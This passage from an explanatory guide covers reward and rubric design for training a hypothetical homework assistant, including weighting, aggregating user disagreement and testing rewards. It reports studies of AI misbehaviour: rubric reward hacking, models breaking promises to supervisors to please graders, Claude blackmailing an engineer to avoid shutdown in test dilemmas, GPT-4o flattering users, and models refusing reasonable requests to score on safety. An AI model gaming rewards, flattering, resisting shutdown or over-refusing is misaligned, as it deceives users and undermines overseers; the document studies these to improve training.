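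The criteria also have to vary separately across the rated answers. An answer that stops before the last step is usually shorter than a full solution. If 90 of 100 rated answers are either short and unfinished or long and complete, only the other ten can show whether the pupils liked the shortness or the missing last step. The fit could then give most of the weight to the wrong criterion and still predict the ratings well. The mistake would show up in training, where the model could learn to write short answers that give away the result. The team should therefore write some answers that have only one of these qualities, such as long explanations that stop at 3x = 15 and short ones that reach x = 5.

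Fitted weights also fail to account for problems the raters miss, such as errors that pupils discover only the next day. OpenAI's GPT-4o update is a warning against giving immediate approval too much weight.

### Hard limits in place of weights

A weighted sum lets success on some criteria make up for failure on another. Shan and Shao call one result "criterion bleeding", in which a model does well on one criterion by sacrificing another, for example by refusing reasonable requests to score well on safety. A team may not want some failures to be offset at all.

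Suppose the invented team adds correctness, with weight w, to its three criteria, whose weights total 1. A wrong answer can score 1 by meeting the other three criteria, while a correct answer that meets none of them scores w. The correct answer is guaranteed to score higher only if w is above 1, and the team may have to raise w whenever it adds another criterion. A hard limit is simpler because any answer with an error gets the same low score, whichever other criteria it meets. Macina and colleagues set this kind of limit for their tutors.

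A very large penalty isn't a safe substitute. Knox warns that training software may clip rewards, which means cutting them off at a fixed maximum and minimum. Suppose the reward is −1,000,000 for a crash and 1 for arriving. If the software clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the crash penalty shrinks to −1, the same size as the reward for arriving.

Hard limits need a reliable grader. If the grader wrongly finds errors in 5% of correct answers, those answers get the lowest score. The model also has to stay within the limit at least some of the time. If all its answers to a difficult problem contain an error, they receive the same score, so training doesn't reinforce the ones closest to being right. The team could keep partial credit for correct steps until the model solves most problems, then introduce the limit.

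### Rubric Response Theory

In September 2026 Yazdani and colleagues proposed a method called Rubric Response Theory, which stops adding points altogether. It borrows from item response theory, a set of statistical models that testing organisations use to estimate a student's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. Here the "student" is one of the model's answers, and the "questions" are the criteria. The probability that an answer meets a criterion is

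P(met) = Φ(a(z − b))

Here z is the answer's quality, b is the criterion's difficulty, and a is how sharply the criterion separates better answers from worse ones. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which converts any number into a probability. A small network predicts a and b from the prompt and the criterion's wording, and updates its predictions as new verdicts arrive during training. The reward is the value of z that best fits all the verdicts on an answer, assuming at the start that most answers are of average quality.

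For example, suppose the rubric has two criteria, both with a = 1. "Short" has a difficulty of 0 and "open about doubt" has a difficulty of 2. With equal points, an answer that is only short ties with one that is only open about doubt. If the prior on quality is standard normal, the method scores the first answer about 0.43 and the second about 0.62.

The researchers compared this with adding points in the usual way, on four sets of prompts and rubrics. With Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, the average share of criteria met was 1.7 percentage points higher. With two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 percentage points. Each condition had only one training run, so part of the 1.7-point gain could be luck.

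The potential reduction in grading may matter more. The method can estimate which criteria will be most informative and have the grader check only those. When the grader checked half the criteria, Qwen3.5-4B's average score stayed within 0.1 points of its score under standard training with all of them. On two of the four sets, each training step took about a quarter less time than when the grader checked every criterion.

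A serious drawback of setting weights this way is that the reward leaves out any points people have assigned to the criteria. In the example, openness about doubt earns more because the model rarely shows it, whether or not pupils care about it. POW3R, a rival method that Yazdani and colleagues tested, keeps some of what users said because it starts from human weights and adjusts them according to how much the current answers differ on each criterion. It scored 0.8 points lower on Qwen3.5-4B.

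Rubric Response Theory also assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality, so a better answer is more likely to meet every one of them. The invented pupils' criteria don't fit this assumption, because a fuller explanation is less likely to be short. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that a version with several qualities could handle such trade-offs. Until one exists, the team could use the method to combine closely related checks, such as whether each line of working is correct. They could then use the pupils' own choices to weigh the combined score against brevity and leaving the last step to the pupil.

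## Deciding whose findings count when users disagree

Fitting weights to pupils' choices gives one set of numbers for everybody, even when the pupils want different things. Such disagreement is normal. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed short written answers by 1,500 people from 75 countries on how an AI should behave. Truthfulness, at 49%, was the only value that more than a quarter of them asked for, and they meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views. People also disagreed about how human-like an AI should be. The percentages are rough because the answers averaged only 40 words and two coders agreed only moderately on their content (a kappa of 0.49).

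When users disagree, a team can average over all of them, protect the least satisfied group, keep only what every group supports, or use different reward functions for different people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on pooled labels applies an implicit rule for combining preferences, even if the team never chose one, and the labels may come from contractors who don't represent the users.

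### One style for everybody

Suppose the invented team wants to choose between two styles of answer. Style X is terse. Style Y explains each term as it goes. One pupil in ten is studying in a language they are still learning, and a survey finds these approval rates:

| | Most pupils (90%) | Second-language pupils (10%) | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style X | 80% | 20% | 74% | 20% |
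| Style Y | 65% | 60% | 64.5% | 60% |

Averaging and the max-min rule can favour different options. The max-min rule scores each option by its approval in the group that likes it least and picks the option with the highest score. Konya and colleagues used this score to shortlist statements for their mental health objectives.

Among 1,000 pupils, switching from X to Y loses 135 approvals in the large group and gains 40 in the small one. A supporter of averaging would therefore oppose the switch. A supporter of max-min would favor it, because most pupils in the large group still approve of Y, while four out of five second-language pupils reject X. The survey can't resolve this disagreement, partly because it doesn't measure how much each approval matters. For example, terse answers may be slightly nicer for the large group but unusable for second-language pupils.

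There are also rules between these two. If a and b are the approval rates in the large and small groups, one family of rules gives each style the score

M = (0.9 × a^ρ + 0.1 × b^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The lower ρ is, the more the score depends on the less satisfied group.

| ρ | Rule | Style X | Style Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average | 74.0% | 64.5% |
| Approaching 0 | Nash welfare | 69.6% | 64.5% |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 61.5% | 64.5% |
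| Approaching −∞ | Max-min | 20.0% | 60.0% |

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) focuses on Nash welfare as a compromise between maximizing the total and protecting against severe imbalance. Nash welfare still selects X here because the small group counts for only a tenth. If the two groups counted equally, Y would win even on a plain average, by 62.5% to 50%. If the groups were instead weighted by size, each second-language pupil would have to count about 3.4 times for the two styles to tie on that average. Interviews can't determine the right value of ρ or the right multiple, so somebody has to choose them and defend the choice.

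*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) builds the max-min rule into training. It uses a separate reward for each group and trains a single model to raise the expected reward of whichever group has the lowest. The rewards must therefore be comparable between groups. With Bradley-Terry scores, where only differences matter, a group whose scores all happened to be 100 points higher would never count as the worst off. Approval rates avoid this because they have the same zero for everyone, though some groups may approve more readily than others.

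### Which groups, and how many answers

The result of the max-min rule depends heavily on how the team divides its users. If the team split the second-language pupils by first language, or looked separately at pupils with dyslexia, a different group might be worst off and a different style might win.

The lowest approval rate among several groups is also unreliable when the groups are small. Suppose ten groups all have a true approval rate of 60%, and the team surveys ten pupils from each. The chance that at least one group shows 40% or less is about 84%, so the team would probably protect a group that scored low only by chance. The twenty original interviews would include about two second-language pupils, far too few to estimate an approval rate.

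Another problem arises when one group dislikes every style, because under max-min the team would choose whichever one that group dislikes least, however bad it is for everyone else. A less extreme option is to set a floor. The team could consider only the styles that at least half of every group approves of, then pick the one with the highest average, which here is Y.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, show that averaging can miss such a floor even when meeting it is possible. Their problem is whose preferences to collect when a team can't afford to ask everyone about everything. A language model guesses each person's choices, and the team buys a limited number of real answers to replace the guesses. Their method ranks each possible question by three things multiplied together:

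- how much the answer should improve accuracy
- the weight the developer has given to that person
- a factor that grows when the current guesses about that person are poor

A team that maximises average accuracy can provably leave one group badly represented, even when its budget would have covered every group's minimum. In training experiments with simulated users, real answers to 20% of the comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap between training only on the model's guesses and training only on true preferences.

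Even if the team records second-language pupils' preferences perfectly, other users' preferences could still outweigh them when the team calculates the reward. The developer's weights also need scrutiny. One example from Ding and colleagues is an educational assistant for guided practice, which might give extra weight to users who prefer Socratic guidance to brief answers. That weight comes from the product's purpose, and users who want brief answers might reasonably ask who decided on it.

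### Keeping only what every group supports

Some teams avoid the trade-off by looking for criteria that no one strongly opposes. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank replies to contested prompts. Participants also rated possible criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could write their own. The researchers published a full set of about 15 criteria per prompt, including contradictory ones, and a core set of up to four per prompt that were highly rated and compatible with each other.

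One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full set, one participant's criterion calls for relevant Islamic context, while another rules out religious commentary unless the user asks for it. Neither criterion is in the core set.

Dropping the conflicts hardly affected accuracy. The researchers tested both sets on new replies ranked by 982 people. The full set put pairs of replies in the same order as the crowd's average ranking 75% of the time, and the core set did so 76% of the time. But an average ranking is a poor test of what a minority loses. Hitzig and colleagues write that the core set often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants.

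The full set keeps disagreement in the data, but scoring removes some of it. Each criterion's weight is its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If half the raters give a criterion +8 and half give it −8, the average is zero and the criterion has no effect. A criterion that a participant wrote has only one rater, so it gets half the weight of a criterion with the same average rating and sixteen raters.

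Requiring consensus also leaves gaps in the reward where users disagree. If the invented team required 66% approval in each group, neither style would qualify. The assistant would still have to answer in some style, and the reward's other terms would determine which one.

### Asking which value is wiser

Averaging, max-min and consensus all treat people's stated views as fixed. Moral Graph Elicitation is designed to find out what lies behind those views and whether people can agree at that level. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested it with 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from the parent of a boy who refuses to do his homework, and one from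 someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

The process has three steps:

1. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asks what the participant would pay attention to in answering. If someone replies with a slogan, it asks what good thing the slogan protects, or for a time when the person lived by that value. It turns the answers into a "values card", with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The card leaves out purely practical considerations. For a dinner with an old friend, whether the restaurant allows intimacy would count, but whether it is open would not.
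2. GPT-4 writes short stories in which somebody moves from one participant's value to another's. Participants read three of these and say whether the person in each became wiser. "Wiser" means that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one, or balances it with something else that matters.
3. Where a majority says yes, the system draws an arrow from the old value to the wiser one for that context. The arrows form the moral graph. PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages by their links, then ranks the values. An arrow from a highly ranked value counts for more.

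The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Nearly all participants (97%) produced a values card, including people who began with slogans such as "Abortion is murder". Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented and 89% thought their value had a fair place in the graph, even though other participants had often judged a different value wiser. The researchers left out conflicts they couldn't resolve, about 4% of cases.

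Another hope for the method was that it would bring relevant experience to the top without anyone choosing experts. On the abortion question, women with experience of the decision most often expressed the value "Informed Autonomy". That value rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one question.

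For the study assistant, the method might find a style that the survey left out, whereas averaging and max-min can only choose between the styles already on offer. A pupil who likes style X might say she looks for the line she is stuck on, and a second-language pupil might say he looks for words he doesn't know. Both might accept a card about finding the right step and understanding every word in it. That would suggest a third style, a terse answer with definitions that open with a tap.

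Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway participants, and GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. The method also relies on voting, since a majority still decides each arrow. Participants judged a map of values without seeing how a model would use it, and two people who both endorse informed autonomy can still disagree about the right reply to the girl.

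The researchers left training for later. They suggested looking up the highest-ranked value for a conversation's context and having people or a language model rate how well each answer follows it. These ratings would serve as the reward. In the grant proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to fine-tune a model, test it with crowd workers and publish a paper. The final report on that grant says only that money from other sources had covered the project.

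The same organisation, the Meaning Alignment Institute, later released *WiseLLama-8B* (2024). Its model card describes a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on synthetic conversations, in each of which a language model worked out what to pay attention to. The training therefore used the idea behind values cards, but the model card doesn't mention the moral graph or its 500 participants, and it states that there is no accompanying paper. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) still describes structured models of value as mostly theoretical, with few implementations. There is no good evidence yet that training on a moral graph gives people answers they prefer.

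### Community models

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI, lets each group write rules for its own model through a process described in its *Community Models*. Members propose principles on a website and vote on each other's. Software then finds clusters of people who voted alike, and a principle is kept only if it has high support in every cluster. Because the clusters come from the votes, nobody has to decide beforehand whether to divide members by age or language. But a minority too small or scattered to form a cluster gets no protection.

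The surviving principles form a constitution. Each time the model answers, it analyses the question against the constitution, drafts a reply, checks the draft and revises it. This involves no reward function or training, so a badly worded principle can't lead to reward hacking, and the community can revise it at any time. The drawbacks are that every answer takes extra computation and the model must already understand the principles well enough to follow them.

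Three of the groups were Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers and people returning to society after long prison sentences. The former prisoners' constitution prioritized legal counsel over contact with parole officers. A general panel could easily have recommended the opposite, because its members might not have known that therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what clients tell them.

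All three groups finished their constitutions and got working models, but their members often made little use of them afterwards. CIP concludes that people using a chatbot alone can prompt it to do what they want, so shared rules matter more where one system serves many people who can't change it, as when a school district introduces AI tutoring for thousands of students. It also found that groups easily agreed on abstract values such as fairness but had trouble saying what the model should do differently. It recommends starting from specific failures, which interviews about real episodes provide.

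### Who keeps the final decision

A developer can run any of these processes and then ignore the result. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, argue that most participation in this field, including STELA, is consultation, in which people give their views but have no power over the final model. Their best example is a public deliberation with about 1,000 Americans that CIP and Anthropic ran. Anthropic acknowledged that the public's principles had little overlap with its own, yet adopted only one of them in later models. Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025), in *Desired behaviors*, add that companies that treat alignment as a technical problem hide the question of who decides which behaviour is desirable and keep it out of democratic debate.

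Developers can argue that public lists of principles need editing. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, the principles from that kind of deliberation included both "The AI should not give advice" and "The AI should be fun". A company that adopted every principle would get a strange model and would still be legally responsible for it. Consultation can also lead a company to change its own principles. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people, found that they largely agreed with its Model Spec, and adopted some changes where they didn't.

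These replies show that consultation can be useful, but they don't resolve the complaint about power, because OpenAI still chose which disagreements to act on. A developer could give up some of that power by committing in advance to a rule, such as adopting every criterion that has 75% support in each group unless it publishes a reason for refusing. The invented team could easily make such a promise to its pupils and teachers.

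Peter and Devlin also object to using any single target. Training towards one group's preferences narrows what a model produces, so its answers may leave out the perspectives of other communities. Better sampling wouldn't fix this, because even a perfectly representative sample has a majority. Peter and Devlin want alignment to happen separately for particular uses and communities, with the people affected taking part.

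Supporters of shared rules worry about everyone having their own model. *OpenAI x DFT*, the first report on the moral graph, sets the goal of a single model that works for both Republicans and Democrats. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* argues that many models, each serving only its operator, would feed arms races and remove people with scruples from chains of command. That argument concerns powerful systems and hardly applies to homework. A school has simpler reasons to want shared rules, since its pupils sit the same exam and their teachers need to know what help the assistant gives. Dividing users into smaller communities also still leaves minorities within each one. A model for second-language pupils would have to favour either those who want translations or those who want to practise.

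### A reward for each person

If the invented assistant used style X for most pupils and style Y for second-language pupils, average approval would be 78%, higher than with either style alone, and the minimum would stay at 60%. But the assistant would have to identify the second-language pupils. If it guessed wrong for one pupil in five in each group, average approval would fall to 74.5%, and approval among second-language pupils would fall to 52%, below the 60% they would give if everyone got Y. Asking pupils which style they want would be more reliable than guessing.

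Such a setting suits the way people often describe their wishes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that many respondents distinguished what an AI should do by default from what it should do on request. A choice between two answers can't record that distinction. Individual reward models like IRDA's could tailor the assistant further, but some people may still get worse service. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) found that mixtures of several models matched groups' preferences much better than any single model did, but some groups were consistently harder to match than others.

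The greater risk is that a personal reward teaches the assistant to agree with its user. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) explains why an overall measure of diversity would miss this. If 60% of pupils think a general was right to retreat, 40% think he was wrong, and the assistant agrees with each of them, its answers will also split 60 to 40 overall. They will look representative, even though no pupil sees the other view. To detect this, a team has to check the answers each pupil gets after stating an opinion, as well as the overall split.

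A sensible compromise is what Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, citing earlier work, call "personalisation within bounds", where people adjust a model to their taste but can't override certain shared rules. For the study assistant, each user could set the length, language and tone of answers, but correctness should be a shared rule. A pupil who is sure that 3x + 5 = 20 gives x = 6 needs to be told that it doesn't, even if he would prefer agreement.

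The last step is a harder case. Some pupils never want to do it themselves, and a personal setting would let them always skip it. Most pupils would probably approve of having the setting, but many teachers would not. Before the team can apply any rule for combining approval, it has to decide whether teachers' approval counts.

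## Testing the reward before training and after launch

By this stage the hypothetical team has used the same twenty pupils to find the reward's criteria and weight them. If the reward's scores match those pupils' judgments, that may only be because the team fitted the reward to them. The first test therefore needs pupils who took no part in the study. They rank a set of answers without seeing the reward's scores, and the team compares their ranking with the reward's.

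### Comparing rankings with new users

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this comparison into one number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is a sequence of situations and actions, such as one car journey. For a chatbot, it could be a conversation or a single answer. The coefficient is

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

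P is the number of pairs in the same order in both the people's ranking and the reward's ranking, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the people's ranking. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

Suppose new pupils rank the four answers to 3x + 5 = 20 that the team scored with its rubric.

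| Answer | Reward | Pupils' rank |
|---|---|---|
| Short, stops at 3x = 15 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Long, stops at 3x = 15 | 0.89 | 3 |
| Short, full solution | 0.67 | 2 |
| Short, contains an error | 0.11 | 4 |

Four answers make six pairs. The reward ranks five of them in the same order as the pupils do and one in the opposite order, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. If the pupils had thought the long answer and the full solution equally good, the coefficient would be 5/√(5 × 6) ≈ 0.91.

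The score counts every pair equally, so it can hide a serious fault. Muslimani and colleagues also get 0.67 for Knox's self-driving car, whose reward ranks a one-in-ten risk of crashing above staying parked. Both rankings have one reversed pair, but swapping two acceptable homework answers is a much smaller mistake. The team should read the reversed pairs as well as the score.

The choice of answers matters too. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using trajectories that differ clearly. In their test task, coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated highly with those from 1,200, but an assistant that covers several school subjects surely needs more than 12. The sample should also include answers with unusually high scores, since training moves the model towards those. The team could have the model write 64 answers to each prompt and show pupils the highest-scoring one alongside a few ordinary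 ones.

Muslimani and colleagues recruited 11 people with reinforcement learning experience to test whether the coefficient helps people choose a reward. The task was a version of the hungry-and-thirsty grid that Booth and colleagues had used to study trial-and-error design. Participants reviewed an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, then repeatedly chose between two reward functions. Without the coefficient, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and six of the eleven did no better than chance. They were right 93% of the time with the coefficient, and 95% when they also saw a chart of the two rankings. They also found the task easier with the coefficient, rating its demands at 1.96 out of 7, compared with 3.19 without it.

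The 93% is probably higher than it would be in practice, because there was no real expert and the researchers generated the ranking from the same measure they used to judge the trained agents. Rankings from real users would be noisier, and the study doesn't count the time needed to collect them. The 65% is more informative because it shows that even people who know the field and have the expert's preferences in front of them often can't tell a good reward function from a bad one by reading it.

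### Reading what a reward model has learned

A low coefficient doesn't explain what is wrong. With a rubric the team can go through the criteria, but a learned reward model has nothing comparable to read. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe an OpenAI method called ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization) that produces a readable approximation. It repeats four steps:

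1. A language model writes candidate rubrics.
2. A second language model, the judge, uses each rubric to compare pairs of answers, and the system measures how closely its preferences match the reward model's.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the first model more likely to write rubrics that match well.
4. The system reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the instructions for the next round.

The match depends on probabilities as well as choices. If the reward model gives answer A a probability p of being preferred and the judge gives it q, the mismatch for that pair is

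p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is zero when the two agree. If the reward model gives 0.75 and the judge 0.5, it is about 0.13.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on judgements from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on judgements from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The rubric for the ordinary users put relevance and concrete results ahead of accuracy, and described usable content as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also listed apparent biases towards accepting the user's premise and sounding confident, and against refusing to guess. The experts' rubric favoured exact answers with few extras, penalised invented details, and ranked a clarifying question above a half-answer. The two groups judged different prompts and answers, which may explain some of the difference between the rubrics.

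The invented team could compare such a rubric with its three findings. If the rubric favours complete solutions and never mentions deadlines, the reward model has failed to capture the exception for deadlines. If it favours confident guesses, it conflicts with the finding that one confident error destroys trust. This conflict could arise even if the team collected its comparisons carefully, because a pupil comparing two answers can't always see which one contains the error.

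ARGO's rubrics only approximate the reward model. For the ordinary users, judges with the learned rubrics agreed with the reward model on about 76% of new pairs, so the rubrics did not account for roughly a quarter of its choices. The team should test any suspicion directly, by writing pairs of answers that differ only in confidence and comparing their scores. Sodhi and colleagues leave open whether editing a learned rubric and training on the edited version would remove the unwanted behaviour.

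### Checking for reward hacking during training

A reward can pass these tests and still fail in training, because the model's answers change. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how this happens with rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in separate runs on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. The reward came from either GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak grader, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three better models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers against the same rubrics but did not influence training.

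Every 25 steps, the researchers examined the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the grader newly marks 100 equally weighted criteria as met and all three members reject 39 of them, the rate is 39%.

| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel on the untrained model's answers | 83% medical, 76% science | 92% in both |
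| Exploitation rate, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score, medical | Peaked at 0.293, then lost a quarter of the gain | Still rising at the end, at 0.316 |

By the end of the training run in the first row, about two in three newly credited medical criteria were false credits, yet the training score was still rising. A team that checked its grader only before training might be satisfied with the 83% in that row and miss this problem. Gunjal and colleagues used the same grader, GPT-4o-mini, in their rubric experiments.

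The grader gave false credit about equally often to answers that met only part of a criterion, answers that only implied the required content, and answers that were on topic but did not make the required point. The strong grader gave about a seventh as many false credits, in nearly the same proportions.

This is a problem for the invented criterion "Reaches 3x = 15 and leaves x = 5 to the pupil", because a careless grader may see 3x = 15 and overlook the x = 5 below it. It would be safer to ask the grader about each half separately and multiply the two verdicts, so that a refusal to help still scores 0.

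Better grading didn't solve the whole problem. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without it. On seven-point scales, completeness had improved by 1.07 points, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the way the rubrics were weighted caused this. About 90% of the weight was on things an answer should contain, and under 9% was on correctness or things to avoid, so a longer answer had more chances to score.

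The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, and no patients or doctors compared the answers. Models judging without a rubric may simply favor shorter answers. But the explanation is plausible, and it suggests using interviews to find the negative criteria that the rubrics lacked, since users often complain about what an assistant does wrong. Two of the three invented findings are complaints, one about long explanations and the other about confident errors.

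### Deciding when to stop or repair the reward

Grading every checkpoint with a panel of three large models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. The model writes ten answers to a prompt with the rubric in its instructions, and the researchers calculate how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four main runs, the signal's correlation with the panel's scores was 0.91 to 0.97, and the signal was at its best within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With the weak graders, the signal and the panel's scores both peaked partway through training, when the training score gave no reason to stop. Because the signal only compares the model with the rubric, it can't detect anything missing from the rubric.

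Mahmoud and colleagues suggest fixing an incomplete rubric by adding negative criteria, changing the weights or updating the rubric during training, but they didn't test these remedies. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding the gaps before training. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. For example, the answer might correctly name Paris as the capital of France but place it in Asia. A second model confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric so that the answer no longer gets full marks. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

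The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the unrepaired ones. A small Qwen model's win rate on a chatbot comparison that corrects for length was 15.6% before training, 18.2% after training on unrepaired rubrics and 24.3% after training on repaired ones. Writing out the bad answers seems to matter, because accuracy was 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects. Yang and colleagues note that mistakes by the model that confirms defects can end up in the rubric. For the study assistant, that model might not count giving away x = 5 as a defect, so pupils should confirm some of the defects.

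The training score itself sometimes falls. In the run that Rao and Callison-Burch describe, the average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the prompts to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the fourth and fifth. The version they selected, from step 25 of 50, wrote answers a third shorter than before training, so it hadn't gained points by padding. The largest improvements were in style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts were still not met.

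Rao and Callison-Burch don't identify the cause of the decline. A team that sees a falling score at least knows to stop, but the rising scores under GPT-4o-mini gave no such signal. The invented team should save several versions of its assistant during training, choose one using a set of prompts reserved for that purpose, and test that version on another set. Pupils should compare the chosen version with the original, because neither set of scores shows which one they would rather use.

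### Models that learn the grader or the test

Training can also teach a model to pursue the grader's approval. Such a model behaves like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, so normal scores can't distinguish the two. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told them apart by changing what models believed about their grader.

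The researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. According to one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. OpenAI explains in a shorter account of the method that a single copy wouldn't be enough, because the documents might change its behaviour merely by drawing attention to one option.

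The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The late version broke its promise 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average, though the trend varied between tests. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so these results don't show how often released models behave this way.

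A study assistant may behave well mainly when a prompt resembles the ones that earned it rewards in training. Test prompts the team writes may be tidier than real ones and resemble the training prompts, so the team should also sample real conversations, with permission, and check whether the assistant leaves the last step to pupils as often there as in the tests.

A team can make its own tests less informative by training on them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used a test in which Claude faces fictional dilemmas and can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas, which lowered the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Examples that also gave ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of those examples lowered it to about 1%. But this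 kind of training didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

A different dataset, in which users faced the dilemmas and Claude advised them, produced the same improvement on the original test with about 1/28 as much text. The resulting model also did best on the separate audit. Most of these experiments used example answers instead of rewards, but Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning.

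Suppose the invented assistant gives away the last step on 30 of 100 test prompts. Adding those 30 prompts to the training set would probably fix most of them, but the team could no longer use them to test whether the assistant had learned the general behaviour. The team should instead write new training prompts and keep the old ones for testing. It should also test the assistant on a subject that training didn't cover, such as chemistry equations.

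### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI had most of these safeguards in place and still released a model that flattered its users. The update to GPT-4o combined the reward for thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks with other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but together they apparently weakened the main reward.

A small change in weights can make training encourage flattery instead of discouraging it. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the main reward and 0.5 higher on predicted approval. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, flattery changes the total by −0.16 + 0.10 = −0.06, so training discourages it. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the change is −0.14 + 0.15 = +0.01, so training encourages it. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its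 weights.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this model was too easy to exploit. He also doubts that people who click thumbs-up are typical users. A thumbs-down usually follows a clear failure, but a thumbs-up may only mean that the user felt good.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, safety tests, hands-on checks by expert testers, and A/B tests, in which some users get the new model and others keep the old one. The automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had instructed models to avoid it in its published Model Spec. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.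 Four of them said users in the A/B test preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Employees opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI confirms that some testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and that the company launched it anyway because users in the test had responded well.

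The A/B test was weak evidence on this question because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which were also part of the new reward. If training teaches a model to get thumbs-up clicks by flattering people, a test that counts those clicks will show an improvement. The testers' unease was more useful because they knew what OpenAI wanted and weren't the ones being flattered.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. One jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

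That earlier version, from late March, had problems too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version because it didn't want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The April update can't explain most of these, since it was available for only a few days, but the cases show why a company shouldn't assume the version it returns to is safe.

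### What OpenAI promised and what it did

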